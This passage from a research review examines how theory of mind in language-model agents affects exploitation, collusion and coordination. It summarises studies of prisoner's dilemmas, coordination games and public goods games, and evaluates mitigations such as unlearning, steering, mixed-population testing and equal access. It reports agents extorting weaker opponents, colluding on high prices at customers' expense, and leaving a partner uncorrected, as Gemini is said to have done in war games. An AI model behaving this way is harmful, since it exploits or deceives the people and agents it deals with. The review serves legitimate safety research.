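The rules still depended on the agents' competence, because the models had to propose the contracts and mediators themselves and vote on them. With mediators, GPT-4o scored only 0.24, while both versions of Gemini scored above 0.85. It also remains possible that all players reject a contract and defect, since none has a reason to change course if they expect the others to do the same. And agents from different companies may have nobody to enforce their agreements.

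### Who improves, and at what

"Better theory of mind" could mean that both agents improve equally in accuracy, that only one improves, or that agents reason more deeply without becoming more accurate. The theories of bargaining and deception described earlier predict different outcomes for each case.

| What changes | Exploitation | Conflict | Coordination |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both become more accurate | Little change, or less | Fewer missed deals, though bluffs about private facts remain | Usually easier, including collusion |
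| Only one becomes more accurate | More | Fewer missed deals if the weaker side gives in, more if it refuses | Easier if the better modeller adapts |
| Reasoning gets deeper but no more accurate | No reliable advantage | More false suspicion | Harder if both overthink |

*Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference* (Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues, 2026) compared one-sided and two-sided adaptation in the repeated prisoner's dilemma, using small neural networks, much simpler than today's language models, in 100-round matches. One network practised against many fixed strategies until it could identify its opponent's strategy during a match and make the best reply. The researchers then froze it and trained a new network against it. The new network learned to extort the frozen one, which gave in because it had learned to make the best reply. But when two extorting networks kept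 learning against each other, both became more cooperative.

Networks that played half their matches against each other and half against random fixed strategies also ended up cooperating. Those that trained only against each other ended up defecting. Networks also ended up defecting when the researchers gave them each opponent's identity in advance, apparently because they no longer had to learn to infer it.

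This supports the prediction that exploitation depends on a gap between the agents. But the cooperation isn't necessarily good for everyone else. Two sellers that both keep prices high are also cooperating in a prisoner's dilemma, at their customers' expense.

In *Adaptive Theory of Mind for LLM-based Multi-Agent Coordination*, Mu, Zeng and colleagues (2026) tested agents running on Llama-3.3-70B in coordination games and set the agents' order of theory of mind directly. In one game, two agents chose A or B in each of 15 rounds without communicating, and each scored 5 points when their choices differed. In another, based on the video game Overcooked, they had 100 steps to cook and deliver a soup in a cramped kitchen.

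| Orders of the two agents | Points in the choice game (maximum 75) | Steps to deliver the soup (limit 100) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 and 0 | 0 | 100 |
| 0 and 1 | 75 | 44 |
| 0 and 2 | 0 | 95–99 |
| 1 and 1 | 0 | 96 |
| 1 and 2 | 75 | 49–51 |
| 2 and 2 | 0 | 84 |

In the choice game, both agents start with the same choice, and the pair scores only if exactly one of them switches. An order-0 agent switches. An order-1 agent expects its partner to switch, so it stays. An order-2 agent expects its partner to stay, so it switches. If both agents are order 0, raising one to order 1 therefore increases the score from zero to the maximum, but raising both to order 1 leaves it at zero.

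Mu and colleagues also built an agent that estimates its partner's theory-of-mind order and adapts. It scored at least 70 with every fixed partner, but two copies scored 0 together when each used the estimate with the best record. Copies that chose among the estimates with some randomness scored about 68, because the randomness broke the deadlock.

These failures depend on a rather artificial setting. When Mu and colleagues added a third option and made the agents' output more random, two order-1 agents averaged 54 points, and some pairs with supposedly compatible orders scored lower. If the agents could talk, they could also agree on who takes A.

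### Thinking about others without understanding them better

In *Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models*, Riedl (2025) varied how much agents thought about each other by changing their instructions. Ten agents each named a number, and the total had to match a hidden target. They couldn't communicate, and after each round they learned only whether the total was too high or too low. If they all reacted the same way, the total would swing above and below the target, so they needed to take different roles.

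Some groups had plain instructions. In a second set, each agent had a character with a name, job and personality. In a third, the agents had characters and were also told to think about what the other agents might do. The effect of that instruction is the difference between the last two columns.

| Model | Success with plain instructions | With characters | With characters and the instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
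| Llama-3.1-8B | 11% | 14% | 5.5% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 53% | 59% | 61% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 60% | 75% | 71% |
| Qwen3-235B | 51% | 71% | 58% |

With about 100 groups per condition, the drops for Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3 are borderline significant, and the other two differences could easily be chance. GPT-4.1, which Riedl tested most thoroughly, showed no significant difference in success between the three conditions. The instruction did give agents in the GPT-4.1 groups more distinct roles and make the groups' behaviour more predictable. Riedl estimates that this indirectly helped them succeed, but that result narrowly missed significance.

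Qwen3 agents sometimes reasoned about the other agents so much that they couldn't finish. They would consider whether another agent's guess had changed, find that they couldn't tell, and start again. Riedl had to tell them to repeat their last guess if they caught themselves re-evaluating it more than once. The extra reasoning didn't help because it gave them no new information about the other agents.

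Deeper answers can also be right for the wrong reason. Li and colleagues' negotiators correctly predicted what their partner believed the negotiator's top priority was 72.5% of the time, although the partner's belief was right only about half the time. Li and colleagues think the negotiators were tracking the shared conversation more than the partner's mind. That could still be enough to do harm, since an agent that knows its partner is mistaken can choose not to correct the mistake, as Gemini did after an accident in Payne's war games.

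*Corrupted by Reasoning* (Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues, 2025) compared models that differ in general reasoning. Seven copies of a model played a public goods game for 15 rounds. Each agent had 20 tokens per round and decided how many to put into a common pool, which was multiplied by 1.6 and divided equally. Agents could also join a group whose members could reward and punish each other. Llama-3.3-70B contributed 18.7 tokens on average, about as many as people in an earlier experiment. GPT-4o contributed 13.7, and the reasoning model o1-mini contributed 5.4.

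Free-riding in Willis and colleagues' public goods game shouldn't be blamed on theory of mind. Selfishness alone is enough to explain it, because each token returns only $1.6/7 \approx 0.23$ tokens to its contributor. Cooperation also didn't always fall with more reasoning. OpenAI's o3-mini contributed 9.3 tokens on its low reasoning setting, 11.1 on medium and 12.6 on high, though the last figure comes from a single run.

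Tewolde and colleagues later found that recent models defected with or without reasoning. GPT-4o free-rode about 80% of the time in their game but never in Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues' game. Tewolde and colleagues had it play a single round and told it to maximise its points, whereas the earlier game had many rounds, no stated goal, and the option of rewards and punishments. These differences probably explain most of the contrast, which supports the view that incentives matter more than theory of mind.

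### What could reduce the harm

Nguyen suggests three ways to reduce the danger of theory of mind while keeping its useful parts. Developers could train a model to lose particular abilities (unlearning), steer its internal activations, or train it to behave well even when someone disturbs those activations (latent adversarial training). He reports no tests of these techniques for this purpose. Steering can change a model's answers about beliefs, but nobody has shown that it can remove a model's ability to manipulate a partner without also removing its ability to help one.

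Helpful and harmful uses of theory of mind may be hard to separate, because both require predicting what someone believes. An assistant needs this ability to work out whether a user who asks for help with a tax return wants advice or an explanation. Street points out that it also needs the ability to recognise a user's harmful intent and refuse. If one company removed the ability from its agent, that agent would face others that still have it, and this one-sided gap makes exploitation easier.

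*Effects of Theory of Mind and Prosocial Beliefs on Steering Human-Aligned Behaviors* (2025) proposes a narrower limit on theory of mind reasoning, restricting it only in high-risk contexts such as financial decisions and personal persuasion. But an agent handling someone's money needs to notice when the other side is misleading it.

Testing agents in mixed populations has better support. In one of Tewolde and colleagues' games, a small Qwen3 model did second best when all six models were equally common, but second worst after the simulated users switched to more successful models. A test against one set of partners would have missed this. Reid and colleagues recommend moving from simulations to isolated tests with realistic constraints, then a small pilot, then monitored deployment. They also suggest multiplying the failure rate seen in simulation by a safety factor. With a factor of five,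 a developer who sees failures in 1% of runs would plan for 5%.

The number of pairs to test rises quickly with the number of models. Six models make 21 pairs, counting each model with itself, and twenty make 210. Varying the task or the size of the group adds more tests. Simulations can also miss behaviour that appears only after models have interacted for a long time. The developer also has to choose the factor of five by judgement.

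Developers could instead give agents cooperative dispositions through prompts or training. Cooperative agents do well together. In the public goods game, GPT-4o earned 48 tokens per agent per round, compared with 40 for o1-mini. But cooperative agents do badly among selfish ones. Without added rules, GPT-4o was the only model in Tewolde and colleagues' tests to average less than it would have if everyone had defected, and simulated users abandoned it. Tewolde and colleagues also point out that this approach relies on users and developers choosing to make their agents cooperative. It is most promising where one organisation controls all the agents, or where contracts and repeated dealings make cooperation worthwhile.

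Equal access to strong agents directly addresses the gap between stronger and weaker agents. Street warns that people who lack a capable assistant for financial, personal or political reasons could be significantly disadvantaged. The people with weaker agents in Project Deal didn't seem to notice their worse prices, so they might not have known to ask for a better model. Equal access would help them whether the stronger model got better prices by reading its counterparts or just by being more capable overall.

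Nobody has tested equal access as a policy, and somebody would have to pay for the stronger models. It could also give scammers those models. If everyone used the same model, a single weakness could affect all of them at once, which Reid and colleagues call monoculture collapse. Equal access wouldn't stop collusion, since two sellers with equally strong agents may find it easier to keep their prices high.
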